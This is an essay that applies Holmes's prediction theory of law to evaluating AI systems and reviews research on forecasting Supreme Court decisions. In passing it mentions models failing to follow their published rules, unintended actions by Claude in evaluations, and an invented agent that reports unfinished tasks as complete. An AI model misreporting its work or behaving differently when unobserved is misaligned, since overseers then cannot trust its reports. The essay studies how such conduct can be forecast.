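# Judging AI systems by predicted conduct: Holmes's prediction theory of law applied to AI evaluation

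## Holmes's prediction theory and how it carries over to AI systems

The prediction theory of law is the view that a statement of what the law is amounts to a forecast of what courts will do. Its best-known source is *The Path of the Law* (1897), a speech Oliver Wendell Holmes gave to law students while he was a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, before he joined the Supreme Court of the United States. The theory has practical appeal because someone who fears a lawsuit needs to know how the judge will rule. The judge's professed principles are useful to that person only to the extent that they help predict the ruling.

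People who evaluate AI systems face a similar problem. Developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and anyone can prompt a model for a description of its values. An evaluator can treat these statements as Holmes's lawyer treated the maxims of the law, using them where they help rather than taking them at face value. Otherwise, the evaluator can forecast conduct from how the system has behaved before and from what its training and its developer's business reward.

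### The argument of "The Path of the Law"

Holmes spoke on 8 January 1897, at the dedication of a new building for Boston University School of Law. Seipp recounts in *Holmes's Path* (1997) that Holmes had already stated the central idea in 1872, when he wrote that the only question for the lawyer is how the judges will act. In 1897 Holmes added a character, the "bad man", and Seipp thinks he did so to shock the professors, practitioners and judges in the room.

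Holmes starts from the fact that people pay lawyers. They do so, he says, because the state entrusts its force to judges in certain cases and will use its whole power, if necessary, to carry out their judgments. People want to know when they risk running into something so much stronger than themselves, so finding that out becomes a business. Holmes concludes that the object of legal study is prediction.

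Lawyers work from six hundred years of case reports, treatises and statutes, which Holmes calls "sibylline leaves" after the sibyls, prophetesses of the ancient world. By reading them, a lawyer learns which facts change the outcome of a case. If a client wore a white hat when he made a contract, the lawyer leaves that out, because the court will act the same way whatever the client wore. On this view, general rules of law are many such predictions condensed into a form that people can remember.

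Holmes then introduces the bad man, who cares nothing for the ethical rules his neighbours live by but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. This man "does not care two straws for the axioms or deductions" of the textbook writers, but he does want to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do in fact. Holmes largely agrees with him, and redefines a legal duty as "nothing but a prediction" that a person who does or omits certain things will suffer for it by judgment of a court.

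Contracts are the clearest example. For Holmes, the duty to keep a contract at common law is a prediction that you must pay damages if you break it, whereas most people think of it as a duty to keep a promise. For example, a merchant agrees to sell grain for $100, and before delivery a second buyer offers $150. The first buyer can replace the grain elsewhere for $130, so a court would award $30. If the merchant breaks the contract, he has $120 after paying damages, which is $20 more than if he keeps it. Holmes's bad man needs only this prediction of damages from his lawyer. Holmes set criminal law aside when he compared a fine with a tax, and he accepted that a court order backed by prison imposes a duty in an intelligible sense.

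The later part of the speech, about judges' reasons, is at least as relevant to AI as the bad man is. Judges write in the language of logic, but, as Holmes puts it, "You can give any conclusion a logical form." A judge can always read an unwritten condition into a contract, and does so in one case and not another because of some belief about the practice of the community or some opinion about policy, which the judge may never have put into words. Holmes suspected that fear of socialism had influenced judges who were not conscious of it. So a judge's published reasons can be sincere and still be a poor guide to what decided the case. Holmes advised lawyers to learn statistics and economics, and in the 1920s and 1930s the legal realists, American scholars who distrusted the reasons judges give, set out to make the predictions he had called for.

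### What Holmes did not claim

Holmes used the bad man's outlook as a technique for studying law, though readers easily take the speech as recommending it. He anticipated this misreading and told his audience not to mistake his words for "the language of cynicism". He called the law the witness and deposit of our moral life, and said that he stressed the difference between law and morals only to help them learn and understand the law. He asked the students to imagine themselves indifferent to "other and greater things" for the moment.

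Scholars disagree about how closely the prediction theory depends on the bad man. *The Descending Trail* (1997), a lecture on Holmes's speech, presents them as two of four closely related ideas. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, argues that they are separable. Even if there is a real moral obligation to obey just laws in spirit as well as in letter, which the bad man ignores, law could still consist of forecasts of what courts will do. Luban seems right about this, and the point is useful for AI because an evaluator can forecast a model's conduct without sentiment and still hold that the conduct should be good.

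Luban also notes that Holmes's bad man is rather tame. He asks what a court would do if someone sued him, and then he obeys or pays. A man who cared only about consequences would first ask whether anyone was likely to catch him. In the 1990s the US tax authority picked about 2% of returns for random audit, and such a man would care more about that rate than about the tax code. Luban objects that a lawyer who tells him his chances of being caught has stopped explaining the law and started explaining how to evade it. An evaluator similarly has to separate predicting how a model will act from predicting whether anyone will notice.

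Holmes's forecasts drew on judges' reasons as well as outcomes. Judges wrote the case reports he relied on, and the reports are full of their reasoning. A lawyer who read only the verdicts would lose much of what makes one case a guide to the next. Luban adds that the bad man cannot avoid the law's moral vocabulary even if he wants to. To predict when a court will make him pay for negligence, he has to know what kinds of behaviour count as negligent, and the legal word keeps much of its ordinary moral meaning. Similarly, someone predicting when a model will refuse a "harmful" request has to learn what counts as harm for its developer and in its training.

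### How a developer makes a model, and what evidence there is about its conduct

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of writing and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives higher probability to the words that follow. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of "Once upon a", which will probably continue with "time" but could continue with "midnight dreary", as in Poe's poem. The program usually picks its words with some deliberate randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The right forecast is therefore normally a probability, however much the forecaster knows about the model.

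Pretraining produces a system that continues text, which developers then train to behave as an assistant. They show it examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the model's attempts at many tasks, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring conduct more likely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them on documents written to fit its published rules, on demonstrations of good responses to difficult questions, and through reinforcement learning in varied settings. It found that each step helped lower the rate of misbehaviour in tests that tempt the model in situations unlike its training.

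The developer deploys the model through an app or a programming interface. Businesses build products on it and add their own instructions and tools, and users type their requests. Thousands of copies with identical weights may be running at once. Each copy's behavior depends on the weights, the business's instructions, the user's words, the tools it can use, and chance.

**Stated values** are one of three kinds of evidence about a model's future conduct. They consist of what the model says about its own values and reasons (its self-report) and the rules its developer has published for it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character and priorities that Anthropic intends Claude to have. It also says that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". It covers Anthropic's general-access models,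 and some models that Anthropic builds for specialised uses do not fully fit it.

The **track record** is observed behaviour, in tests and in use, along with the conditions under which it was observed. For example, Anthropic's *Alignment* research page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and the company's own internal use. The conditions are essential because "The model deleted a file" is of little use to a forecaster who doesn't know the model's instructions, just as a verdict is of little use without the facts of the case.

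**Incentives** are what training rewarded in the model, and what the developer gains or loses by the model's conduct. Askell and colleagues openly describe Claude as central to Anthropic's commercial success. An article in Lawfare suggests that Claude's careful moral training may be producing a better product as well as a safer one, and that it may give the company an argument against liability if Claude causes harm. Here commercial incentives and the published rules seem to favor the same conduct, though they may not always.

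These kinds of evidence overlap because developers train on their own rules. Anthropic uses its constitution to generate example conversations and rank responses, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026). Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026), considers using the document to create and grade training data more important than giving it to the model as instructions. A rule that a grader applies in training is both a stated value and part of what training rewarded. An evaluator who counts these as two independent pieces of evidence will be too confident.

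### Courts and models side by side

With these pieces in place, the comparison runs as follows.

| In Holmes's account | With an AI system |
|---|---|
| The client, or bad man, who wants to know what the court will do to him | The user or regulator who wants to know what the model will do |
| The lawyer who makes the forecast | The evaluator |
| The court | The model |
| Reported decisions, with their facts | Track record |
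| Statutes and treatises | Published rules |
| The reasons in a judge's opinion | Self-report |
| Policy preferences and pressures behind the decision | Incentives |

Caputo also considers models closely analogous to judges, because both apply general language to new situations under the influence of past examples, and because both legal theorists and AI researchers try to predict and shape the resulting decisions. He is mostly interested in shaping them, and he draws on the legal philosophers Ronald Dworkin and Cass Sunstein for ideas about how rules and cases should work together in training. Holmes is a more natural guide for people outside the developer, who have no part in training the model but have to live with what it does.

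The theory assumes that outside position, since prediction is a tool for the people a decision affects. A judge who is unsure of the law cannot settle the question by predicting her own decision. As Luban remarks of this familiar objection, any answer she reached would be right simply because she had reached it. Likewise, a model cannot choose between two answers by predicting which one it will give.

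Holmes's white hat example also applies to AI systems, but the evaluator has to do more testing. Holmes's lawyer knew from long experience that the court would ignore the hat, whereas an evaluator has to test which details of a prompt affect a model's answer and may find that a trivial change in wording does.

Legal writers have also used Holmes's theory to treat the AI system as the bad man, who predicts how human law will punish it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) considers whether sanctions such as disabling an AI agent or confiscating its assets could keep it within the law, and contrasts this with H. L. A. Hart's picture of people who accept rules as standards for judging conduct. In this report, people predict the AI system's conduct. The two uses overlap where a model's response to rewards and penalties is evidence of what it will do.

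### Where the comparison is weak

A court's decision settles the law of the case. Holmes imagines a written contract to deliver a lecture, with no date in it. One party thinks it means within a week, and the other thinks it means whenever he is ready. The court holds both to a reasonable time, which neither had in mind, and that becomes their contract. A model's decisions don't settle what its rules mean. If Claude misapplies a passage of its constitution, the meaning of the passage doesn't change. Askell and colleagues do ask Claude to interpret the document where it is unclear, but they call the document the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude. Where Claude's behaviour doesn't match the company's intentions, they promise to disclose the gap, and they don't treat the behaviour as a new reading of the rules.

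An evaluator cannot learn what the rules require by watching what the model does. Even an accurate forecast that a model will do something in nine cases out of ten leaves open whether the rules allow it. Asking other models does not reliably settle the question either. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five language models judged whether given responses complied with given rules. For many of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest on some responses. Instructions on how to interpret the rules reduced the disagreement.

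Courts are also more or less bound by their own past decisions, which is partly why old cases predict new ones. A model is not bound by its past answers in this way, and in most uses it has no access to them. Caputo puts training data in the place of precedent. If this is correct, the regularity in a model's conduct comes from its weights and the setting it runs in, and a forecaster can rely on that regularity as long as both stay the same.

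Often that is not long, because developers continually update and replace their models. Judges are few and serve for years, and a lawyer in 1897 rarely had to consider whether both the judge and the statute had changed since the last case. OpenAI tested six of its models for compliance with its Model Spec, the document that serves as their constitution. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. The later GPT-5.3 Instant reached 84% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The trend is mostly upward, but GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking, and OpenAI points out that the Model Spec had changed since it trained the older models.

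Copying helps forecasters because they can put the same case to a model a thousand times and vary a single detail, which nobody could do with a judge. But Kolt notes that agents built on the same base model are likely to share its quirks and act in highly correlated ways, so a wrong forecast about one copy will probably be wrong about all of them.

Holmes assumed that the state would carry out whatever the court ordered. Luban answers that courts depend on sheriffs, police and other officials, so a bad man who cared about results would have to predict what all of them would do. A model's output may likewise pass through a filter or wait for a person's approval before it has any effect. A forecast of harm, rather than of what the model writes, therefore has to include those other parts of the system.

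In OpenAI's test, someone who had read the Model Spec and assumed that GPT-4o followed it would have been wrong in about 28% of cases. But counting those errors required the Model Spec, and in untested situations the published rules may be the best evidence available. The question is therefore when a forecast based on track record and incentives is more accurate than one based on stated values, and when it still needs those values.

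## How well judges have been predicted, and from what

Judges are a good test case because people have tried to forecast their decisions for more than a century and courts publish the reasons for their rulings. The original legal realists distrusted those reasons, but they published hardly any forecasts and never predicted decisions better than people could from the reasons. The common claim that this is true of realists in general is false, because in the Supreme Court's 2002 term a statistical model that took no account of the justices' opinions forecast more cases correctly than a panel of legal experts. Nobody has cleanly compared predictions from judges' reasons with predictions from other evidence, and the most accurate forecasters have used both.

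### What the realists promised and delivered

The realists wanted to turn Holmes's idea into a science. Karl Llewellyn, a Columbia law professor and leading realist, told new law students in 1930 that rules mattered to them so far as the rules helped them predict what judges would do. To show that a method predicts decisions, someone has to write down forecasts beforehand and check those forecasts afterwards. Llewellyn admitted in 1931 that he knew of no published results.

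Underhill Moore of Yale probably came closest. He thought that courts react to how far a transaction departs from ordinary business practice. In his banking studies, he first worked out what banks in a given place normally did, for example when they took money from a customer's account to cover an overdue loan. He then measured how far the bank in a lawsuit had strayed from that practice, and expected the court to correct a large departure. This is a real forecasting method that doesn't need the judge's opinion, but it took a great deal of fieldwork to cover very few cases. Moore later counted parked cars in New Haven, but that study showed how drivers responded to parking rules, not how judges decided cases. Neither project produced a series of forecasts that could be compared with a lawyer's.

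The realists had a theory of why prediction should work. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter argues that most of them thought judges respond mainly to the facts of a case, in patterns an observer can learn, rather than deciding on whim. Those facts may include ones the official rules don't mention. The realist Herman Oliphant gave the example of promises not to compete, which courts sometimes enforced and sometimes didn't. Their stated rules didn't explain the difference, but Oliphant noticed that courts tended to enforce the promise when the seller of a business had made it to the buyer, and to refuse when an employee had made it to an employer.

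But Oliphant found his pattern in old cases, and a pattern that fits old cases may fail on new ones. Most later scholars had the same problem. Stiglitz's *The Predictable Court* (2026) traces the quantitative study of justices' votes back to the 1940s, and one influential school came to explain those votes mainly by the justices' ideology. But Martin, Quinn and colleagues pointed out in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* (2004) that both political scientists and legal academics had concentrated on explaining past decisions, and few had tried to forecast future ones.

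### Six facts against 83 experts

Political scientists Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn worked with legal academics Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim to forecast every case the Supreme Court heard in the term that began in October 2002. For each case, they forecast whether the Court would affirm or reverse the lower court's decision and how each justice would vote. They posted the forecasts on a website before oral argument, when the justices publicly question each side's lawyer.

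The statistical model used six facts about a case: the court it came from, the area of law, the type of party bringing the appeal, the type of party opposing it, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the appeal argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional. The researchers built decision trees from the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided. Each tree was a short series of questions about the six facts that ended in a forecast. In Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's tree, for example, a liberal ruling in the lower court led straight to a forecast that she would vote to reverse.

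The 83 experts were 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers, and 38 of them had clerked for a justice. Each expert predicted only cases in their own field and could use any information they liked.

The model predicted 75.0% of the cases correctly, and the experts' individual forecasts were correct 59.1% of the time. A client who could consult all the experts on a case would probably follow the majority. The majority was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21, or 66% correct, and the experts tied in the other 7. Martin and colleagues estimated that the majority would have been right in 64.7% of all the cases if one more expert had broken each tie. In a sample of 68 cases, luck could explain the gap between 64.7% and 75.0%, since two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

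The experts were slightly ahead on individual votes, by 67.9% to 66.7%. A forecaster can get more votes right but fewer cases because some votes matter more to the outcome than others. In a 5–4 decision, someone who predicts eight votes correctly still picks the wrong winner if the ninth belongs to the majority. The experts were least accurate on O'Connor, who often cast the deciding vote on that Court.

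The model's mistakes show what its six facts leave out. It wrongly predicted the outcome of *Lawrence v. Texas*, in which the Court struck down a state ban on gay sex and overruled its own 1986 decision upholding such a ban. Nothing in the model's inputs could indicate that the justices were ready to abandon a precedent. All six facts were also the same in two cases about race in admissions at the University of Michigan, so the model had to predict that O'Connor would vote to reverse in both. She did so in the case about undergraduates, but voted to uphold the law school's policy. She distinguished the two because the law school considered each applicant individually, while the undergraduate college awarded automatic points for race. Justice Lewis Powell had drawn much the same distinction in 1978, so a forecaster who had read the Court's past reasoning would have known to look for it.

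The experts also did much better than the model on technical questions of procedure. One case asked whether a defendant could move a lawsuit from a state court to a federal one. All three experts correctly forecast that the justices would affirm unanimously, but the model forecast a 5–4 reversal.

The contest was only partly a test of judges' reasons. According to Epstein, in *Forecasting Supreme Court Decisions*, the researchers consulted experts to tap a common belief among legal academics that decisions reflect law and legal principle. The experts gave great weight to the Court's earlier opinions, but most of them also reported that the justices' policy preferences and ideology were important to their forecasts, so their score of 59.1% reflects more than judges' reasons. The model also relied partly on law. Its inputs included the area of law, and the 628 past outcomes came from justices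 who were, at least some of the time, applying legal rules. In practice, the contest compared forecasts based on a few crude facts about every earlier case with forecasts based on detailed knowledge of a few cases.

Still, it is enough to refute the claim as a general rule. A method that ignored everything the justices had written predicted outcomes at least as well as experts who had spent their careers reading it. Half of the model's inputs were the court of origin and the identity of the parties, which large majorities of the experts had dismissed as unimportant.

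### Later forecasts and the habit of reversing

A score of 75% is less impressive than it sounds, because the Supreme Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews. The Court picks its cases from thousands of requests a year, and the justices are more likely to take a case if they suspect the lower court got it wrong. Feldman (2026) reports in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* that the petitioner, the side asking for review, has historically won at least 66% of the time. Someone who always forecasts reversal will therefore be right in about two cases out of three. In the 2024 term, this rule would have been right 73% of the time. Stiglitz ran a slightly simplified version of the 2002 model on that term, and it scored 72%.

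Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, forecast two centuries of decisions with a program trained, for each term, only on earlier terms. The program averages the forecasts of many decision trees, using facts like those in the 2002 model plus each justice's record of reversing, dissenting and leaning left or right. The Court affirmed more often than it reversed for most of its history, so always forecasting reversal would have done badly. Their baseline instead repeats the most common outcome of the previous ten terms. The program beat it by less than three percentage points of accuracy on cases and by nearly six on votes. The researchers chose the ten-term window with hindsight, which helps the baseline. The program's advantage shrank in the most recent years, under Chief Justice John Roberts.

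Crowds have done better. In 2009 Josh Blackman, one of the three, founded FantasySCOTUS, an online league in which anyone can earn points by forecasting the justices' votes. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, analysed forecasts by 7,284 players on 425 cases and tried more than 275,000 ways of combining them, such as counting only experienced players or those with good records. The best combination got 80.8% of cases right. Someone choosing a combination in advance should expect a little less, because the best of so many attempts usually owes something to luck. The crowd got 83.05% right in the 2023 term and 76.36% in the 2024 term, according to *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors.

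Researchers now use language models to make these predictions too. Stiglitz took an open model, Llama 3.1, and trained it further on cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms. He calls it the Experience Model, after Holmes's remark that the life of the law has been experience and not logic. For each case, the model receives information from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the oral argument transcript, and gives a probability that each justice will vote to reverse. He tested it on the 2024 term. Other researchers have prompted general-purpose models without further training. Haim and colleagues (2026), whose work Stiglitz describes, did this for the 2023 term. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, tried GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, all released in 2025, on every case argued in the 2025 term.

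| Forecaster | Terms | Inputs | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, statistical model | 1816–2015 | Facts about the case and the justices' past votes | 71.9% of votes, 70.2% of cases | Commonest outcome of the previous ten terms: 66.2% of votes, 67.5% of cases |
| Katz and colleagues, best crowd combination | 2011–2016 | FantasySCOTUS players' forecasts | 80.8% of cases | Always reverse: about 63% of cases over 35 recent terms |
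| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 2023 | Anything players choose to use, up to the decision | 83% of cases | Petitioners' historical win rate: about 66% |
| Haim and colleagues | 2023 | Prompts to general language models | 76–82% of cases | Petitioners' historical win rate: about 66% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 2024 | Anything players choose to use, up to the decision | About 80% of votes, 76% of cases | Always reverse: 65% of votes, 73% of cases |
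| Stiglitz, Experience Model | 2024 | Lower court's decision, briefs, oral argument | 74% of votes, 82% of cases | Always reverse: 65% of votes, 73% of cases |
| Stillwell and Harrington | 2025 | Four general language models | Some surprisingly accurate forecasts, but the usual measures overstated skill | The justices' ordinary ideological line-up |

In 2024, always forecasting reversal would have been right in 41 of Stiglitz's 56 cases, and his model was right in 46. The model correctly forecast 7 of the 15 affirmances but wrongly forecast affirmance in 2 cases where the Court reversed. The crowd was right in 42 of 55 cases, barely better than always forecasting reversal, although it did far better than that rule on individual votes. The crowd also had more information, because players can read commentary and change their forecasts until the decision, while Stiglitz's model had to make its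 forecasts by the end of oral argument. The model's lead of about four cases in one term is too small to show that it is generally better than the crowd.

News of the decisions may also have leaked into Stiglitz's data, because he used other language models to extract information from the court documents, and their training text might have included that news. He is running his model publicly on the 2025 term before the cases are decided, which is a more convincing test.

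Stillwell and Harrington warn that much of the accuracy they measured in predicting votes reflected the justices' ordinary ideological alignment, not any analysis of the case. Suppose a forecaster always predicts that the six conservative justices will outvote the three liberals. If the Court decides unanimously for the conservative side, the forecaster gets the winner and six of the nine votes right without knowing what the case was about. The four models predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow technical grounds.

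Famous cases may also be easier to predict. Stiglitz's model was right in 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to release its most controversial decisions, but in only 67% of those from March to May. Kirill Muzyka, the political science student who won the 2024 FantasySCOTUS season, likewise finds technical cases about statutes harder than high-profile constitutional ones, because the justices often come to the technical cases without firm views. Legal documents seem to help with less ideological cases. In cases about judicial power, where the six-fact model had done much worse than the experts, Stiglitz's model got 11 of 12 right, compared with 9 for always forecasting reversal. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that forecasters need the legal arguments most when ideology is a poor guide.

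Forecasters also disagree about whether the Court has become easier to predict. Katz and colleagues thought in 2016 that the Roberts Court was less predictable than its immediate predecessors. Blackman (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) finds the Court more predictable now because the new appointees have left fewer votes in doubt. The crowd's accuracy fell from 83% to 76% between two recent terms, which suggests that the Court's predictability still varies a good deal from year to year.

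### What the justices say in court

The 2002 forecasters worked before oral argument and the crowds after it. To measure how much oral argument adds, Stiglitz trained a second version of his model on the same material without the transcripts. It predicted 70% of votes correctly, compared with 74% for the full version. It predicted 40 cases correctly (71%), compared with 46 (82%) for the full version and 41 for always forecasting reversal. It identified only 3 of the 15 affirmances and wrongly forecast affirmance in 4 other cases.

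The gain varied by justice. Accuracy rose by ten points or more for Sonia Sotomayor, Ketanji Brown Jackson and Neil Gorsuch, and modestly for Roberts and Elena Kagan. It hardly changed for Brett Kavanaugh, Amy Coney Barrett, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, and in some instances it fell slightly. Stiglitz suggests that Sotomayor and Jackson may reveal their views more openly when they ask questions. The explanation may be different for Gorsuch. The model got only about 55% of his votes right without the transcripts, so perhaps his views are too intricate for the other information to capture, and his questions supply what is missing.

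Human forecasters use the same evidence. Muzyka relies mainly on oral argument and pays particular attention to friendly questions, since justices press both sides but rarely help the side they will vote against. When the argument leaves him unsure, he turns to the justices' previous decisions and general philosophy. He finds Alito one of the easier justices to read, but Stiglitz's model predicted Alito's votes less accurately than any other justice's, and the transcripts barely improved those predictions. One may be using cues that the other misses, or the difference may be chance, since the model's data included only 55 of Alito's votes.

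Oral argument can shift prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. When the Court heard a challenge to President Trump's tariffs in November 2025, traders put the government's chances at about 40% that morning and about 25% after the argument. They had barely reacted when the two sides filed their briefs. The government lost. But the justices' questions at argument can also mislead. Feldman notes that the argument in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police access to phone-location records, had appeared to favour the government, but the Court ruled 6–3 that the police had carried out a search.

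A question from the bench may reveal which way a justice leans without revealing why, so these results don't establish that judges' reasons predict their decisions. Stiglitz describes a study of 28 cases in which Roberts found that the side asked more questions lost 86% of the time, a pattern anyone could find by counting questions without understanding them. Stiglitz's own data include the number of questions and interruptions as well as their legal content, so his comparison can't separate what the justices argued from how they behaved. It does show that a forecaster who ignored everything judges say, on the ground that their words are only rationalisation, would lose useful evidence.

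### Why judges' reasons carry information

A judge's stated reasons can help a forecaster even when they poorly explain why she decided as she did, because courts use them afterwards. Lower courts have to follow the Supreme Court's reasoning in similar cases. The decision in *Chatrie* was a surprise, but it made other decisions easier to forecast. A lawyer can now expect a trial judge to treat a similar demand for phone records as a search, whatever that judge thinks about police powers. Some of the six justices in the majority may have had motives they never wrote down, but those matter little to the trial judge, who has only the opinion to work from.

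The possibility of appeal strengthens the effect, since a trial judge who ignores the opinion can expect a higher court to reverse her. Publicity also strengthens it, even where no higher court will review the decision. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 1995 that people who give a reason commit themselves to following it in similar circumstances. A judge who writes that a statute should be read literally will look inconsistent if she reads the next one loosely, and lawyers and colleagues will quote her words back to her.

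Some of the mistakes of Stiglitz's model fit this account. In *Thompson v. United States*, a man had been convicted of making false statements to a federal agency under a law that prohibits false statements but not merely misleading ones. The model forecast that Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, probably because they are usually unsympathetic to criminal defendants. They voted to reverse. Stiglitz's explanation is that their professed commitment to the text of statutes outweighed their usual leaning. A forecaster who took their stated method seriously might have done better here than one who looked only at which side they usually vote for.

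In another case from the same term, the justices' professed principles seem to have predicted their votes less well than their ideology did. Texas required websites with sexually explicit material to check their visitors' ages. Alito and Thomas have often used the First Amendment, which protects free speech, to reject government regulation, and the model expected them to vote against the Texas law, but they voted to uphold it. Stiglitz thinks the model may have given too much weight to their legal philosophy in this case and too much to their ideology in *Thompson*. Both explanations came after the votes, and a forecaster would have needed to know in advance which factor would matter more in each case.

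The Supreme Court is also likely to be the court least bound by reasons, because no higher court can reverse it and it can overrule its own precedents, as it did in *Lawrence*. Lower-court judges have less freedom, so stated rules should predict their decisions better. An evaluator has to test whether a language model's reasons bind it at all.

### The cases that never reach the Court

Supreme Court figures also call for caution because they cover a tiny and unusual selection of disputes. In 1984 George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that when both sides can see who is likely to win, they will usually settle to save the cost of a trial. The disputes that remain are the uncertain ones, and each side should win about half of them under certain conditions, including reasonably good forecasts by both sides and similar amounts at stake.

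An invented example shows how much settlement can distort measured accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 contract disputes. In 900 of them the rules give a clear answer, which a court would follow, and in the other 100 forecasting from the rules is no better than a coin toss. The parties settle 880 of the clear disputes, so 20 clear ones and all 100 unclear ones go to court. Someone who forecasts from the rules will be right in the 20 clear cases and about 50 of the unclear ones, or 58% of the cases a researcher can observe. If all 1,000 disputes went to court, the same person would be right in 95% of them.

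Earlier studies of Priest and Klein's theory mostly had to use the share of cases that each side won. That share can be misleading, because a 50% win rate might come from a mixture of certain winners and certain losers. Stiglitz could instead use his model's estimate of each case's chance of reversal. For the 2024 term, these estimates cluster somewhat above 50% and average about 65%, and very few cases look hopeless for either side. This is roughly what the theory would suggest, given the Court's preference for cases it wants to reverse.

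The parties' stakes also affect how predictable the cases are. Stiglitz's model did worst on criminal procedure, where it got 6 of 10 cases right. He suggests this could mean the law in that area gives judges a lot of discretion. But someone facing years in prison has reason to pursue even a weak argument, while a company with the same odds would probably settle. If that explains the result, the forecasts are poor partly because of who brings the cases, and the rules may work well for most people who are never involved in an appeal.

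Holmes's bad man would usually be one of those people, since he'd be happy to stay out of court. We can learn little from the studies of the Supreme Court about how often his lawyer's predictions would be right. If anything, the studies understate how useful the rules are to him.

### Courts can make themselves harder to predict

Forecasters depend on information that courts release, and Stiglitz thinks courts could control how predictable they are by choosing what to release. In the federal appeals courts, a small panel of judges usually hears each case, and which judges sit can affect the result. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., names the judges about two months before oral argument, which it hoped would lead some parties to settle. Other appeals courts give one or two weeks' notice, and some wait until the morning of the argument.

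Courts can also hide how individual judges think. The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes a single unsigned opinion and no dissents, and Germany's constitutional court published no dissents until 1971. Without individual votes to learn from, a forecaster could not use most of the methods described above. AI developers have at least as much control over what outsiders can learn about a model.

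Stiglitz sees good reasons for a court not to become perfectly predictable. Law changes when people bring cases they will probably lose. Thurgood Marshall, who argued against school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education*, was unsure whether the Court was ready to end it, and Stiglitz thinks a statistical model would probably have forecast defeat. If parties trusted such forecasts completely, they would settle or give up, and courts would have fewer chances to reconsider old rules. Forecasts could also influence judges. Roberts said in March 2026 that going against a machine's confident prediction might take "a great deal of courage". A forecast could then come true partly because the judge had seen it.

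### What a clean test would need

Researchers would have to test judges' reasons and the realists' kind of evidence separately to settle which predicts better. One forecaster would get only past opinions and the legal arguments in the new case. Another would get the facts, the parties and the judges' voting records, but nothing the judges had written. Both would forecast the same future cases, and researchers would compare their forecasts with a simple baseline and with those of a forecaster given both sets of information. The separation would still be imperfect, since an opinion describes the facts and a voting record partly reflects the rules.

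Stiglitz's comparison of predictions made with and without oral argument shows that this kind of experiment is practical, and someone could do the same with judges' opinions. The work should extend beyond the Supreme Court, which decides fewer than 60 cases a term and has no higher court above it. Stiglitz names the federal appeals courts as the next step for his own model, because they decide many more cases and precedent constrains them more tightly. If judges' reasons ever predict their decisions better than their records do, it should be in those courts.

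## Setting the forecast question and reading the track record

People who forecast Supreme Court decisions have a ready-made question, because nearly every case ends with the justices affirming or reversing. An evaluator of an AI system usually starts with a vaguer question, such as whether an agent is honest. Nobody can mark a forecast about that right or wrong, so the evaluator first has to rewrite the question to have a definite answer and a date.

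In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024), Chan proposes that regulators use such questions to test developers. The regulator would design new tests similar to those a developer had already run, describe them to the developer's staff, and ask the staff to predict the results without running the model. If they did little better than chance, the regulator would have reason to doubt that they knew how the model would behave in use. Chan suggests comparing them with a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size. He concedes that running more tests might be an easier way to gain confidence. But an outside evaluator often can't run more tests and has to forecast from whatever record exists.

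### The procedure

Take an invented case. A company gives office tasks to an AI agent, and the developer's published rules say that the agent always admits when it has left work unfinished. The company wants to know how often the agent will break this rule. An evaluator would take these steps in order:

1. Name the behaviour and the conditions. A breach is a final message that presents a task as complete when a required part is missing. The evaluator decides who will judge this and notes any condition likely to matter, here how much pressure the agent was under to finish.
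2. Fix the period and the model version. The forecast covers the next 100 tasks, with the same model, instructions and tools. If the developer replaces the model halfway through, the forecast no longer applies.
3. Choose the baseline, the simple forecast to beat. It could be the agent's overall breach rate so far, or the rate for the previous version.
4. Write down a probability for each case before looking at any outcome, and keep the list where nobody can change it.
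5. Score every forecast, and score the baseline in the same way.

The order protects evaluators from hindsight. Someone who already knows the outcomes can easily choose a definition of "unfinished" that makes the forecast look accurate, or a baseline that is easy to beat.

A weak baseline can make ordinary knowledge look like insight into a particular system. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) discusses programs that read an agent's log and predict whether the agent will fail. One of them, by Cho and colleagues, scored 0.941 on a set of telecom customer-service tasks and 0.799 on programming tasks. The score is the chance that the program rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5. But a program could do well on this measure just by recognising hard tasks. A fairer test measures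 how well it distinguishes failures from successes by the same model on the same task.

### The Brier score and calibration

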